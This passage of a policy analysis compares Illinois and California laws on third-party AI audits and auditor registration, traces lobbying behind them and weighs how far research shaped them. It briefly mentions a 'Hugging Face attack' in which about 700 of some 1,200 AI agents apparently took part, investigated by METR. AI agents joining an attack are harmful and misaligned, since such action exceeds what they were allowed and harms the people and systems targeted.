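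The Act should also survive some forms of federal legislation. A developer may comply by meeting a federal standard instead, but only if the state recognises that standard as substantially equivalent, including in requiring outside audits.

### California regulates auditors

Newsom signed two bills on auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an AI developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 changed so much that descriptions of it are often out of date. It began as a bill on occupational therapists' records. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injuries. A later draft reduced that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Drafts after that replaced the plan with a state commission that would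 write safety standards.

The final law has no such commission and no special protection from lawsuits. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law sets no date for recognising the first one. A court hearing a claim for harm may consider an audit, but the audit does not settle the case.

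AB 1405 is stricter, but only on auditors. Under the signed version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls for an AI system meet state law. They may not audit their own work, or assign an audit to anyone who had a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

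The table compares these laws with the original proposal.

| | Regulatory markets | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must AI companies use an outside body? | Yes | Yes, the largest developers | No | No |
| What does it check? | Outcomes set by government | Compliance with the company's framework and disclosure rules | AI risks, by methods the auditor proposes | Controls needed to comply with state law |
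| Who approves it? | Government, by licence | Nobody | State agency, by voluntary recognition | State agency, by compulsory registration |
| Who chooses and pays? | The company | The company | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company |
| Main date | None | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria by January 2028 | Registration from January 2029 |

California built a way to approve auditors without creating much demand for them, while Illinois created the demand without a way to approve auditors. Together the two states might support a profession that neither would have produced alone. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had a point, but few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party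 Oversight* notes that Illinois's 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. California's register of auditors will open a year after the first Illinois audits are due.

### Who wanted audits, and who pays for them

The record for SB 813 doesn't support the possible objection that AI companies backed the California bills, so the audits must suit them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from July, names the non-profit Fathom as the bill's sponsor and lists no leading AI developer among its supporters. TechNet, a trade association, opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. The list predates the final amendments, so companies may have changed their positions later. One supporter, Eticas, sells algorithm audits, so it had an obvious interest in the bill.

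The objection fits Illinois better, because OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported SB 315. According to MultiState, OpenAI wanted the nearly identical state laws to become a national standard in practice, a strategy it called "reverse federalism". A company facing a different law in every state may reasonably prefer one known audit duty. That duty also binds its largest rivals, and in the race model a shared minimum lets a company put more into safety. The law could therefore do some good even though the companies support it. But they backed an audit of their own frameworks, which is far easier to pass than an audit against standards set by someone else.

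Anthropic had asked for more than this. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing by outside experts, with the power to block a dangerous release. The company also proposed licensing evaluators and funding them from pooled or public money, so that they would not depend on any one developer.

Dependence on the developer is already a practical problem. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the inquiry used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. An investigator that needs the company's help to pay for an inquiry is in a weak position to start one the company doesn't want, though this doesn't show that METR softened its findings. Utah legislators are now considering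 how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, Keith reports.

### Applying the four tests

Safety frameworks pass the first three tests more clearly than almost any other proposal in these cases. The laws require developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test for them and plan what to do, which is the distinctive structure ARC Evals described. The idea's path into law is also documented. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the Seoul pledge spread the practice, and Wiener's office said that SB 53 built on the companies' commitments. The proposal came two years before the law, so the timing fits too.

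Leading companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models, so some kind of safety disclosure would probably have come without the research. Researchers had more influence on linking test results to planned responses, which the general promises about testing did not do. Competition weakened the most demanding response, a pause, and American legislators left it out of legislation.

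The evidence for regulatory markets is thinner. Illinois's law fails the first test because it has neither licensed regulators nor outcomes set by government. California's recognised verification organisations are closer to Clark and Hadfield's design, and a supporting letter from the Omidyar Network described an early version of SB 813 in almost the same terms, with the state setting outcomes and independent experts verifying them. But the Assembly committee's 23-page analysis never cites their paper. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, instead credits Newsom's expert panel, which had recommended independent evaluation.

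Clark and Hadfield's paper came first, but Illinois would very likely have required audits without it. SB 1047 had included them in 2024. The following February, Daniel Didech, who later helped sponsor SB 315, introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which proposed a yearly outside audit of whether a developer followed its own safety protocol. The Hugging Face attack could not have prompted the Illinois law, because Pritzker signed it five days before the attack began. The attack may have helped the California bills, which Newsom signed two months later.
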